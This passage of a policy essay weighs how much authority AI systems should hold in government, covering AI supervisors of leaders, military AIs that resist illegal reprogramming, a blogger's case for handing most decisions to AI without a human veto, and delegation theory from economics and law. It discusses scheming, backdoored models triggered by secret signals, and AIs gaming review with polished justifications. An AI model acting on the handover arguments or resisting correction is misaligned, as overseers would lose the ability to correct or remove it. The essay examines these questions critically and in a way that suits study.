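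Supervision also has to stop somewhere, so the people at the top usually have nobody watching them. Few leaders would agree to have another person monitor them all day. Gooen proposes an AI that sees their private communications but reveals only serious failures, while human evaluators test the AI without seeing the private material. An organisation could also require both a person and an AI to approve sensitive actions. Governments could then require AI companies to meet stricter standards of this kind before building more dangerous systems.

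He answers three objections. The first is that this would help a dangerous AI gain power. He replies that a heavily restricted system can flag misconduct without any executive powers, and that a dangerous one might gain power wherever people first used it. He admits that AI would add complexity, but thinks consistent software could make decisions that are easier to follow than those of leaders whose biases go unchecked. He also accepts that people might trust the tools too much, and hopes that clear warnings about their limits would prevent this. This last reply is the least convincing, because officials who want less work have a strong incentive to ignore the warnings.

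A commenter on the article argued that policymakers currently need thousands of officials to carry out a policy, which probably stops some terrible ideas, and that automating those jobs could remove this check. Gooen replied that he wants to add to existing institutions, perhaps with more people in government, and does not recommend replacing top executives with AIs anytime soon.

Shulman wants more independence than this for AIs in the police and the army. Democracies survive partly because soldiers may refuse to join a coup, and machines that obeyed one commander would remove that protection. He therefore wants military AIs to reject illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Several political factions would audit the AIs jointly, and a large majority would have to approve the AIs' motives.

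An AI that accepts every correction is only as safe as the person correcting it, which is a strong argument for some independence. An AI can have this independence and still be corrigible, but it then has to recognise who is entitled to correct it. Shulman mentions constitutional crises in Latin America in which the president, congress and supreme court disagreed and the army ended up choosing a side. An AI in the army's position would also have to choose.

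### Handing over most decisions

In June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog made the case for a full handover in a personal guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation. Bentham's Bulldog argues that designers can make AIs more virtuous than people, because evolution did not select people for their morals. The essay also argues that AIs will be far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to deal with threats that develop too quickly for any person to decide how to respond.

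In this view, AI advisers would not be enough because people ignore moral advice. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and hardly anyone takes the suffering of wild animals seriously. People have already made the moral changes they found easy, so an AI's most important recommendations would tend to be the ones they resist most. Shulman's advisers help leaders get what they already want, such as re-election or an end to a lockdown, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to decide because people may want the wrong things.

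The same reasoning leads the blogger to reject a human veto, since letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would make him play worse. The port fees example in the previous section partly supports this, because a board needs a lower error rate to remain useful as the AI's proposals improve. But Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and anyone can see who has won. A board exists mainly for cases where the AI might be pursuing a different goal and people would find out too late.

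The essay sets six conditions for a handover. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming. They must be very good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and coherent enough to do so only for good reasons. They must also be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, which in most cases means immensely more intelligent than people. Finally, they need a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the major decisions but consult them.

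The handover could be gradual. If digital minds received political rights and became very numerous, they would eventually outvote everyone else. Rival groups could instead agree to let AIs decide because each group expected the AIs to agree with it. People could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

Bentham's Bulldog guesses that, if there are moral truths to discover, a future guided by a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. A future in which people muddle through would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best. If these guesses were right, a handover with a 2% chance of the best future would beat human control even if it otherwise produced nothing of value. But nobody has measured these quantities, and a badly made AI could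 produce a future much worse than nothing. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble, and would generally delay the handover until people were sure the AIs were aligned.

### Why governments tie their own hands

Economists have an older argument for independent decision-makers, which holds even if those decision-makers are no wiser or more virtuous than politicians. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up with worse results than one that cannot change its plans.

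"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. Once there are houses, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams. Announcing in advance that there will be no dams does not help, because nobody believes it.

Their main example is inflation. Let *π* be the inflation rate, *πᵉ* the rate people expected when they agreed their wages, and *y* the output gap, which is how far output is above its normal level. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper and raises output:

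*y = b(π − πᵉ)*.

The government wants zero inflation and output that is *k* above normal, perhaps because taxes keep the normal level too low. It tries to minimise the loss

*½π² + ½λ(y − k)²*,

where *λ* is the weight it gives to output. Kydland and Prescott used unemployment instead of output. Robert Barro and David Gordon introduced a quadratic loss of this kind in 1983, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004).

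Suppose *b* = 1, *k* = 4 and *λ* = 0.5, and that the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is 4. If it creates inflation of 1.33 instead, output rises by 1.33 and the loss falls to 2.67, so it breaks the promise. People foresee this and expect 1.33, but then the government's best choice rises to 1.78. Expectations match policy only when people expect an inflation rate that the government has no reason to exceed.

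To find that rate, take *πᵉ* as given and set the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives *π + λb(y − k)* = 0. Since people expect the right rate, *y* is zero, and

*π = λbk*.

Inflation is therefore 2, output is no higher than normal, and the loss is 6 instead of 4. The government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

The problem arises because today's wage agreements depend on tomorrow's policy, and tomorrow's policymaker will treat those agreements as settled. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even if everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers know exactly what their actions will do. The policymakers in their model also take the whole future into account.

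### A delegate who wants something different

One solution is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that this can benefit society. In the example, a banker with a *λ* of 0.1 produces inflation of 0.4 instead of 2, and the loss, measured by society's own preferences, falls from 6 to 4.08.

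The drawback is that Rogoff's banker responds less to shocks. Suppose an oil crisis or a bad harvest would change output by *ε* after people have agreed their wages. The banker offsets part of this with inflation, leaving a change of *ε/(1 + λb²)*. If the shock would cut output by 3, a banker with society's preferences limits the fall to 2, while Rogoff's banker lets output fall by 2.73. The table shows how this affects society when typical shocks (one standard deviation) are small or large. Its last two columns leave out the loss of 4 that is common to all three bankers.

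| Banker's weight on output (*λ*) | Average inflation | Fall in output after a shock of 3 | Society's extra loss, typical shock of 2 | Society's extra loss, typical shock of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 12.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.73 | 0.92 | 13.57 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 16.00 |

With these numbers, the banker with a weight of 0.1 does better than one who shares society's preferences as long as the typical shock is below 6.6. A banker who gives output no weight removes the inflation problem but does slightly worse than the 0.1 banker even when shocks are small. This matches Rogoff's general result that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

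A later paper, Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, argues that a government can avoid weakening the bank's response to shocks. The bank would give output the same weight as society does, but its inflation target would be below the rate society wants. In the example, the target would be −2, the bank would overshoot it by 2, and average inflation would be zero with the full response to shocks. In the model, this works only if one year's output does not affect the next year's.

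Other remedies do not require delegation. Barro and Gordon showed that a government may keep inflation low to protect its reputation, and Kydland and Prescott suggested that policy changes take effect only after a delay. Many governments chose delegation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, and that early comparisons across countries supported the idea that independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment. Part of that correlation may have another cause, since a country whose voters hate inflation is more likely to have both low inflation and an independent central bank.

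### How far the economic argument applies to AI

Greater intelligence would not solve Kydland and Prescott's problem. A superintelligent AI that shared society's preferences exactly and decided freely each year would also produce inflation of 2. To do better, it would need a binding rule or a goal that differed from society's in a carefully chosen way.

An AI could have one advantage over a human banker: a government could publish the AI's goal and let anyone check it, whereas people have to guess a banker's preferences from speeches and past decisions. Nobody can reliably check an AI's goal yet. Shulman points out that developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and that buyers would find it very difficult to rule this out. Until someone can check reliably, the public may know less about an AI's preferences than about a banker's.

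The economic argument also calls for a different kind of AI from the one Bentham's Bulldog proposes. A delegate lowers expected inflation only if people can predict what it will do, but the essay proposes AIs whose values change when they find better arguments. If the AI might decide next year that unemployment matters more than it had thought, workers will allow for that in their wage demands.

A power to overrule the delegate also reduces the benefit of delegating. Suppose people see a one in four chance that the government will step in and set inflation itself. With the 0.1 banker and no shocks, they now expect inflation of about 0.71 instead of 0.4. If the government then leaves the banker alone, inflation is only 0.43, and output falls 0.29 below normal because wages were set for higher inflation. A board's power to override an AI is useful when the AI may be wrong, but here it does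 harm even when unused, because people expect that the board may give in to temptation.

Delegation works as it does in the model only if a policy field has a measurable goal, overseers with a known bias, and a delegate with known preferences. Monetary policy comes closest, but even there the goal is less clear than it looks. *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025) points out that US law requires the Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but doesn't specify what to do when these conflict. The Federal Reserve chose its own 2% inflation target. Among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives its target from the government. Central banks also make choices that benefit some groups more than others, and an AI that took over their work would have to make those choices too.

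Flood protection comes fairly close. The bias is known, and engineers can estimate the damage and the cost of the dams. But a law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem without a delegate. Similarly, once an invention exists, governments are tempted to let everyone copy it, because that is then the efficient policy. A fixed patent term protects inventors from that temptation without an AI.

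The case for independence is harder to make for taxes on savings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that once people have saved, a government can tax the income from their capital at 100% without discouraging those savings, and that people who foresee this save nothing. An independent body could promise a lower rate. But it would also decide how much of the tax bill falls on people who live on wages, and voters disagree about that for reasons unrelated to broken promises.

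Public procurement has a well-known bias, since officials may favour their friends. Prices are easy to compare, but quality is harder to measure, and the Albanian case suggests that whoever writes the criteria can still decide the winner. Governments tend to spend too little on pandemic prevention, but a pandemic that never happens leaves no result to measure. In foreign policy or criminal justice, people do not even agree on which way leaders tend to err. Most of the high-stakes decisions that Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over are of this kind, so the success of independent central banks is little evidence for doing so.

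### Checking an AI before the handover

Bentham's Bulldog agrees that giving power to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, but considers this a reason to wait, not an objection in principle. Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years people will either be dead or know whether they have solved alignment, and expects them to be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. The essay proposes handing over power in steps as people's confidence grows.

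Waiting is sensible, but it does not test whether an AI can be trusted. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, the evidence would come too late to help people decide. The essay would accept consistent friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved as evidence of alignment. However, Soares and colleagues' argument about systems that behave well only while people can correct them applies here, because no trial can fully reproduce the moment when people give up control. Researchers would have to read the AI's motives from its internal workings, which the essay offers as alternative evidence.

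Testing for skill in philosophy may be harder still. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best people in the field, but also notes that philosophers have not agreed on the difficult questions, such as whether adding a barely happy person makes the world better. They could judge whether an AI argues well, but they have no agreed answers to check its conclusions against. Bentham's Bulldog leaves this problem to a later essay and thinks the odds of solving it are decent.

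The essay offers more practical suggestions for preventing people from seizing power by controlling the AI. An international project could build the AI, or governments could act only when AIs from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind agreed on a plan. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to slip its own interests into the plan. It would be less effective against errors the systems share, which are likely if developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

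### Taking power back

Handing power to AI might be impossible to undo, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control can also make mistakes permanent, since people have kept harmful institutions for centuries. Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious reason why starting with human control and possibly moving to AI control later would be safer than the reverse. If the handover comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would keep a legal procedure for taking power back, comparable to a constitutional convention, and would train AIs to worry about locking in any values too soon.

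The first order is probably safer, however, because people who keep power can still hand it over later, but may need the AI's cooperation to recover it once they have given it up. The essay also says that a full handover would eventually give AIs control of the legal system. The procedure for taking power back would then depend on the AIs that people wanted to remove.

This matters less for a small handover. If an AI sets interest rates badly, parliament can repeal the law that gave it the job, as long as the legislature, courts and police do not depend on the same system. The reply that a handover can be reversed is therefore reasonable for a single agency but weak if the AI runs most of government.

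### Values that change on reflection

An AI that reflects on its values may adopt ones that the people it serves would reject. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human values will change greatly over long periods anyway, and that the only way to prevent this is to fix today's values permanently, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society. If change is unavoidable, the blogger would rather have it directed by careful reasoning than by competition that favors whichever values spread fastest.

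The reply shows that a change in values is not in itself an objection to AI rule. But when human values change, the people affected take part in the change and can resist it if they find the arguments bad. An AI's values could change in a week and bind people who had never heard the arguments. The essay compares a handover to AI with leaving the future to later generations. Later generations do have different values, but they have to live under their own decisions, and parents have some influence over their children's beliefs.

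Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to do what they would want if they were wiser. Someone about to drink poisoned water has reason to stop, even without knowing about the poison. But that person already wants to live and lacks only a fact. An AI that concluded that humanity should give up most of its resources to create vast numbers of barely happy minds would be correcting people's goals, and many people would not accept that they would agree if they were wiser. Bentham's Bulldog replies that moral truths, if there are any, are by definition worth caring about, and that if there are none, the AI should look for a compromise between human values. But people would have to rely on the AI to tell them whether moral truths exist.

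The final objection is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, and that democracy may be valuable mainly because it produces good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that nearly all future beings may be digital, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that they could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one, and that human rule might ignore their interests completely. This argument assumes that such minds would be conscious and that someone would create them in those numbers. Even if both assumptions are true, the argument supports protecting digital minds more clearly than letting AIs rule. Laws made by people have protected children and animals without giving either the vote, though often late and badly.

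## The case for independence within a limited mandate

A parliament could let an AI set port fees without seeking approval for each one, as long as the fees stayed within a published range and the harbour covered its costs. People would check how the AI reached its decisions, whether it had kept to the range, and whether ships were queuing for days. The AI's mandate would end after five years unless parliament renewed it. This avoids the delays and mistaken refusals of a board that reviews every proposal, and it gives the AI no general power to govern. But it works only if people can write the task down, measure how well the AI does it, and take it away from the AI.

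### Which decisions an unelected body may take

Governments have long given tasks to people whom voters cannot remove. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out when they should. He defines an independent agency as one insulated from the day-to-day politics of both the government and the legislature. It controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have secure jobs, and it does not need a yearly vote for its budget.

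Expertise alone does not justify independence. Tucker points out in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. By this argument, superior knowledge, the usual reason for giving an AI power, justifies only letting it advise.

Tucker's better reason for independence is that governments have difficulty keeping promises, as in the inflation example in the previous section. But nearly every part of government has that difficulty, so Tucker adds two conditions. The public must broadly agree on the purpose, and the agency must not make big choices about basic values or about who gains and who loses. Hardly anyone wants volatile inflation or more financial crises, whereas Americans disagree deeply about environmental policy. Tax and social security fail the second condition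 because they are mainly about distribution. Port fees might qualify if parliament first settled how much of the harbour's cost shippers should pay, but the pension age would not, however good the AI's forecasts were.

Tucker also has rules for how to delegate. The legislature should debate the objective in public and make it clear enough for others to monitor. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, restrict people's freedoms no more than its objective requires, and disclose enough for the legislature to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal the arrangement. A committee should make the decisions, with each member having one vote.

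The committee rule is hard to apply to an AI. Committees spread power, inform the public by disagreeing openly, and stop one member from replacing the legislature's goals with his own. Five copies of the same model would provide few of these benefits, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Tucker also expects insulated officials to work well because their reputation depends on it. Reputation may not influence an AI in this way, so its overseers would need either good evidence of its goals or a real willingness to end its mandate.

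### How central banks answer for their decisions

Central banks come closest to meeting these conditions. In *Central Bank Independence* (2026), Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes their independence as freedom to use legally defined tools to pursue a clear public mandate, paired with "hard accountability".

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), which sets six tests for any AI with authority, explains how central banks are held accountable. Legislators can compare inflation with a published target. Central banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, and their leaders have to testify before legislators, who employ economists to help them judge the answers. Politicians can also replace those leaders through appointments. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. For example,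 a governor who explains policy badly still has to testify and may not get another term.

In the United States, the president appoints the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, with the Senate's consent, to staggered terms of 14 years. One term ends every two years, so a president can normally fill two seats in a four-year term, and more if governors leave early. The Federal Reserve meets Tucker's demand for a clear objective less fully, since it chose its own inflation target. Some countries let the government overrule the central bank in exceptional cases. In Australia, the treasurer holds this power.

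An AI could meet a target and publish its records at least as easily as a central bank can. Its testimony would help only if legislators could understand it. Rost notes that replacing personnel has no equivalent when the decision-maker is not a person. A government could buy a different system at the end of each term, but that requires a competitor good enough to take over, and the prospect of losing the contract would put pressure on the supplier more than on the AI.

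Even central banks are easier to hold to account for interest rates than for preventing financial crises. Wilkins notes that financial stability has several objectives, and that success often means a crisis did not happen. Tucker objects that bank supervisors insist they cannot publish the condition of the firms they supervise, so legislators can judge them only after a bank has failed. An AI that supervised banks under the same secrecy would be equally hard to judge, even if it kept complete logs.

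### Supervising a body that knows more than its overseers

Congress and the courts already oversee agencies that know far more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs those agencies. An agency may also have different goals from its overseers, perhaps because an industry has captured it. Overseers who intervene constantly lose the benefit of delegating, but an agency that defines its own objectives may drift away from its purpose. Overseers of a capable AI face the same problem. When nobody outside an agency can judge whether its decision is right, administrative law has overseers check how the agency reached it.

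One of Caputo's examples is the threshold at which AI companies must comprehensively test a system for dangers, such as those in biology or cybersecurity. Setting this threshold requires knowledge of the system, outside threats and several sciences, so an AI could do much of the work. Caputo only outlines how the law would apply to this case, and the details that follow are illustrations.

Congress may not delegate power to an agency without giving it an *intelligible principle* to follow. An instruction to keep AI safe would leave an AI policymaker to decide how much safety is worth. A better instruction might require full testing whenever early results suggest at least a 1% chance that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The AI policymaker would then decide which early results meet that threshold. Tucker thinks American judges have reduced this doctrine to opaque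 terms of art, and wants a stronger version for independent agencies.

Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates *major questions*, which are matters of great significance. A general power to set testing thresholds would therefore not allow the AI to ban all large models or decide what risk of mass death the country should accept. Caputo suggests that people may have to design critical risk thresholds themselves, or closely instruct and oversee the AIs that do. In Caputo's example, an accountable person might still accept or reject the AI's proposal. That makes the system an advisory AI, so the example supports less independence than this section's position requires.

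An agency must also give its true reasons, not justifications invented afterwards. If the AI chose a high threshold because testing is expensive, it could not later defend the choice by citing a study in biology. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check a language model's stated reasons by examining its internal workings or by monitoring the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such checks could eventually give more assurance about an AI's reasons than anyone has about a human official's. Until then, a reviewer could run the system again without the study. If the threshold stayed the same, the study was probably not the reason.

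In *hard-look review*, courts check whether an agency considered all the evidence and explained its choice. A reviewer does not need to know the right threshold to notice that the AI ignored three of twelve laboratory reports, or treated two similar models differently without explanation. This should catch carelessness. It is weaker against a capable system whose goals favor the wrong threshold, because the system could write a flawless justification for it. An AI might need only minutes to build a convincing record for a bad decision, which takes human agencies months of staff time.

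Under *notice and comment*, an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses before finalizing it. People affected by a rule often know things the agency does not. A laboratory technician might point out that new equipment has made a supposedly difficult step routine, and an AI setting the rule would have to respond. The AI could read every comment, but companies could also use AI to send thousands of them. Developers could also use a published threshold to work out exactly how to stay just below it.

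Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law fits AI badly in many ways. Administrative law's procedures reduce how much overseers need to know, but someone still has to judge whether the reasons given are good.

### Agency independence in American law since 2024

For forty years, under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, American courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now interpret such statutes for themselves. This is helpful for an AI with a limited mandate, because a court would decide how wide the AI's range was, and the AI could choose where within that range to set a threshold.

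Protection from dismissal has since become much harder to get. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, without citing any of the grounds the statute required. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with him in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). They held that the commissioners' protection from dismissal violated the separation of powers, and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision that had permitted it. The majority reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him so that he can answer to the voters.

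On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Trump had tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud. The majority held that he needed a substantial cause and had to give her notice and a chance to respond. It based the Federal Reserve's special position on history, since the country's first national banks had also been independent of the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far. Dozens of other agencies have similar protections, which the Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes as on precarious legal footing.

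An AI that made and enforced federal rules would probably be doing what the justices consider executive work. The president would then need the power to dismiss the official responsible for the AI, and could choose a successor willing to retrain it or switch it off. Congress could still write a narrow mandate, but it probably couldn't protect the AI from the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for precedents from the country's founding when it considers further exceptions to the president's removal power, and an AI agency has no obvious precedent. Among other countries, Britain has many independent agencies, according to Tucker, while Germany's constitution formally allows none except the central bank.

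The two American rulings rest on different ideas of accountability. In the Slaughter case, officials were accountable because an elected president could dismiss them. Tucker thinks that a clear objective from the legislature can make an agency accountable, and that job security lets it pursue that objective when doing so is unpopular. The majority in the Cook case argued similarly that a governor who could be fired for any misstep would have that in mind when voting. This applies even more to an AI that makes thousands of decisions, because a minister who wanted to replace it could always find an error to cite. A mandate should therefore state in advance how serious an error must be to justify replacing the AI.

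### Authority that grows with the record

A mandate does not have to stay the same size. In a model of organisations that use AI advice, Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats the AI's share of authority as something to adjust as evidence arrives. The organisation keeps an independently checked way of making the decision, called the reference, and combines it with the AI's recommendation:

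*u = αu_AI + (1 − α)u_ref*.

Here *u* is the final decision and *α* is the AI's weight, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the *α* in Aghion and Tirole's model). Suppose the port's existing formula gives a fee of €100 and the AI recommends €120. A weight of 0.25 gives a fee of €105, and 0.75 gives €115.

The AI supplies its recommendation, its stated confidence, and probabilities for conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether shipping is entering a slump. The organisation adds its own belief about those conditions, the reference decision, the AI's past reliability and other diagnostics. It does not treat the AI's stated confidence as a measure of how much to trust it.

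The organisation updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability it already gave each condition by the AI's probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If past data suggest a 10% chance of a slump and the AI gives 70%, the new figure is

*0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%*.

Dixon then calculates a score called Belief-at-Risk, designed to capture how uncertain the organisation is, how sharply its belief has just changed, and how much harm it expects. The best weight gives the highest expected value after penalties for operational risk, Belief-at-Risk, departing from the reference, and intervening. Dixon multiplies the Belief-at-Risk penalty by *α*, so it is zero if the AI has no authority. The full model also counts how today's choice affects later decisions and what the organisation can learn.

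A simpler version with one decision shows how the weight moves. Suppose that following the AI completely would bring an expected gain of *v*, with partial gains in proportion to its weight. Let the Belief-at-Risk penalty be *αR* and the penalty for leaving the reference *α²D*, and ignore the rest. The best weight is then

*α = (v − R)/(2D)*,

kept between 0 and 1. If *v* is 10, *R* is 2 and *D* is 8, the AI gets a weight of 0.5 and the fee is €110. If conditions become unstable and *R* rises to 8, the weight drops to 0.125 and the fee to €102.50. Once *R* reaches 10, the port goes back to its old formula. A better record would raise *v*, and the weight with it.

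Dixon tested the full model in simulations against five simpler rules. These included giving the AI a fixed share, trusting it above a set level of confidence, and following a rule modelled on American guidance on how banks should check their models. All the rules used the same information and objective. When the AI was consistently poor, a rule that quickly moved decisions back towards the reference did best. Dixon's method scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. Its investment performance was also competitive in a replay of historical markets.

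These results are encouraging but limited. The rules were compared on the objective that Dixon's method is built to maximise, which favours it, and trading is much easier to score than most policy. Many decisions also cannot be averaged, since a regulator must either approve a vaccine or reject it. In such cases the AI's authority could expand one type of case at a time, starting with those where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Keeping a reference process costs money, but it would also keep some officials practised at making decisions.

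### Routine success and rare crises

Suppose the AI sets 250 fees a year for ten years without a serious error. If the decisions are alike and independent, its overseers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 800 contain a serious error. But if a severe crisis has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is about a 60% chance that the decade contained none.

Two AIs might set routine fees equally well, even though one would handle a crisis well and the other disastrously. Their records would be identical, so overseers could not use them to tell the two apart. Overseers who start out 70% confident that their system would cope in a crisis should still be 70% confident after it has set 2,500 fees well. General competence probably carries over to crises to some extent, but overseers cannot learn how much from routine cases.

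A good record is less reliable evidence when mistakes take years to appear, a problem Wilkins calls the "long fuse" of financial stability. An AI that let banks take slightly too much risk would have excellent results until the crash. Dixon's method can reduce the weight given to the AI as a crisis becomes more likely, but only if the designers included that kind of crisis and estimated its cost. Simulated crises would provide some evidence of how an AI would act in a real one, although it might behave differently if it recognised the simulation. A good record on routine work should therefore qualify an AI only for more routine work, and the mandate should list the events that return decisions to people.

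### How limited mandates grow

The main objection to this position is that the mandate may grow even if the AI never tries to extend it. If the AI sets port fees well, the government may add harbour investment to its mandate, and then the railways that serve the harbour. Each step may be sensible, yet nobody decides whether one system should run the country's transport. Tucker argues that legislators already delegate too easily because they know technocrats will deal with whatever they leave undone. Rost expects constant pressure to delegate more if an AI is better than people at every task.

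The proposed remedy is a mandate that ends unless the legislature renews it. Rost includes this in the definition of a bounded AI authority. Tucker would also let an agency combine tasks only if they are closely connected. Each task would have its own committee, and most of its members would sit on no other committee. American law now places a similar limit on the Federal Reserve. The ruling in the Cook case bars Congress from giving it powers "attenuated from monetary policy", according to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026).

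The early national banks show that a renewal requirement can end an institution's mandate, and that ending it can do harm. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811, but after severe financial instability it created a second bank five years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed that bank's renewal in 1832, and the country had no central bank for almost 80 years. The Supreme Court partly blames his campaign against the bank for the panics that followed. Legislators who fear such results may renew an AI's mandate even if it has performed badly, so a deadline restrains the AI only if someone else is ready to do its work.

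Crises also expand mandates, and the new powers often remain afterwards. Rost discusses the Roman dictators, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The people around him expected him to leave and could make him regret staying. Twentieth-century governments, by contrast, often kept emergency powers well beyond their original limits.

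Tucker wants the law to settle in advance what happens when an agency could help in a disaster but lacks the legal power to do more. Elected politicians could grant a formal, temporary extension of its powers. If the agency already has the power but would be using it in a way nobody had imagined, it should still consult them, as Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done. Baltensperger (2019), in *Tucker, Paul*, a review of Tucker's book, calls this a very subtle and difficult issue, because crises demand flexibility while good policy is systematic. Wilkins would require a public justification for emergency tools, rules for escalating their use, a plan for ending it, and an independent review afterwards. If politicians had no time to meet during a crisis, the AI would need a small set of temporary measures approved beforehand.

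Vague wording can enlarge a mandate without a crisis or a new law. Tucker lists American examples, such as "just and reasonable" energy charges and air standards with an "adequate margin of safety". An AI that applied the second phrase would be deciding how many illnesses to prevent and at what cost. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital. These aims are unranked, so a new chair can change the commission's policy by changing the emphasis. Retraining an AI could have the same effect, and fewer people might notice.

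Tucker would give the agency an objective specific enough that it never has to choose its own mission. After *Loper Bright*, American courts can also enforce the boundary without deferring to the agency. But the boundary can be vague. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in the Cook case, asked whether all the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers are closely enough connected to monetary policy, and whether those that are not may stay. With an AI, legislators could find some of this vagueness before the mandate took effect. They could give the system several hundred borderline cases and rewrite the wording wherever they disliked its decisions.

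## The case against giving an AI authority under either arrangement

Several arguments in political philosophy imply that an AI would have no right to set port fees, even if it had done so for ten years without a serious error and researchers could prove that it wanted exactly what the public wants. These arguments apply whether the AI runs independently or answers to a board, and some of them count against the board as well.

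### Why being right does not make anyone the boss

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the word authority for the moral power to require or forbid actions by command. He calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*, and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, and Estlund argues that expertise does not give it authority in place of their consent.

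Estlund does not deny that some people know better than others what a government should do. In another essay, he grants that such knowledge would give them some claim to power, though not a conclusive one. But he argues that people who doubt the expert may be reasonable even when they are wrong. If knowledge were enough to justify authority, and the pope really knew God's will, atheists would have to obey laws based on Catholic doctrine. Estlund therefore requires a justification that is acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Many mistaken beliefs qualify, though the belief that one's own race should rule does not.

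An AI might correctly identify the best pension age, but a citizen might doubt its answer because she distrusts the company that built it. She is neither crazy nor vicious to do so, and on Estlund's view her doubt means that the AI's expertise doesn't give it the right to decide, however accurate it is.

Accuracy still matters to Estlund, who thinks democratic laws bind people partly because the procedure tends to produce good decisions. If fairness were all that counted, a country could toss a coin instead of voting. He compares the democratic procedure to a jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer who believes the prisoner is innocent may not open the cell, even if the jailer is right. An AI that judged guilt better than juries do would likewise have no right to override a verdict until people accepted it as part of the procedure.

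If every reasonable citizen came to accept that an AI system was reliable at setting port fees, Estlund's objection to it would no longer apply. A parliament that delegates fee-setting by law has also followed a democratic procedure. His argument is therefore strong against the general handover that Bentham's Bulldog proposes, but much weaker against a narrow mandate that parliament can repeal.

Parliament might keep the power to repeal but never dare to use it. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), people's authorisation of a ruler has to be conditional, and it would become unconditional if they believed the AI was superintelligent, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. The objection also applies to powerful AI advisers, because influence alone could have this effect.

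In a 2006 debate on Cato Unbound, Estlund argued in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* that reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or college graduates have superior judgement. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* that majorities boss people around too, and that economists who block a tariff are protecting consumers from the majority. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he added that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's defence of democracy was close to circular.

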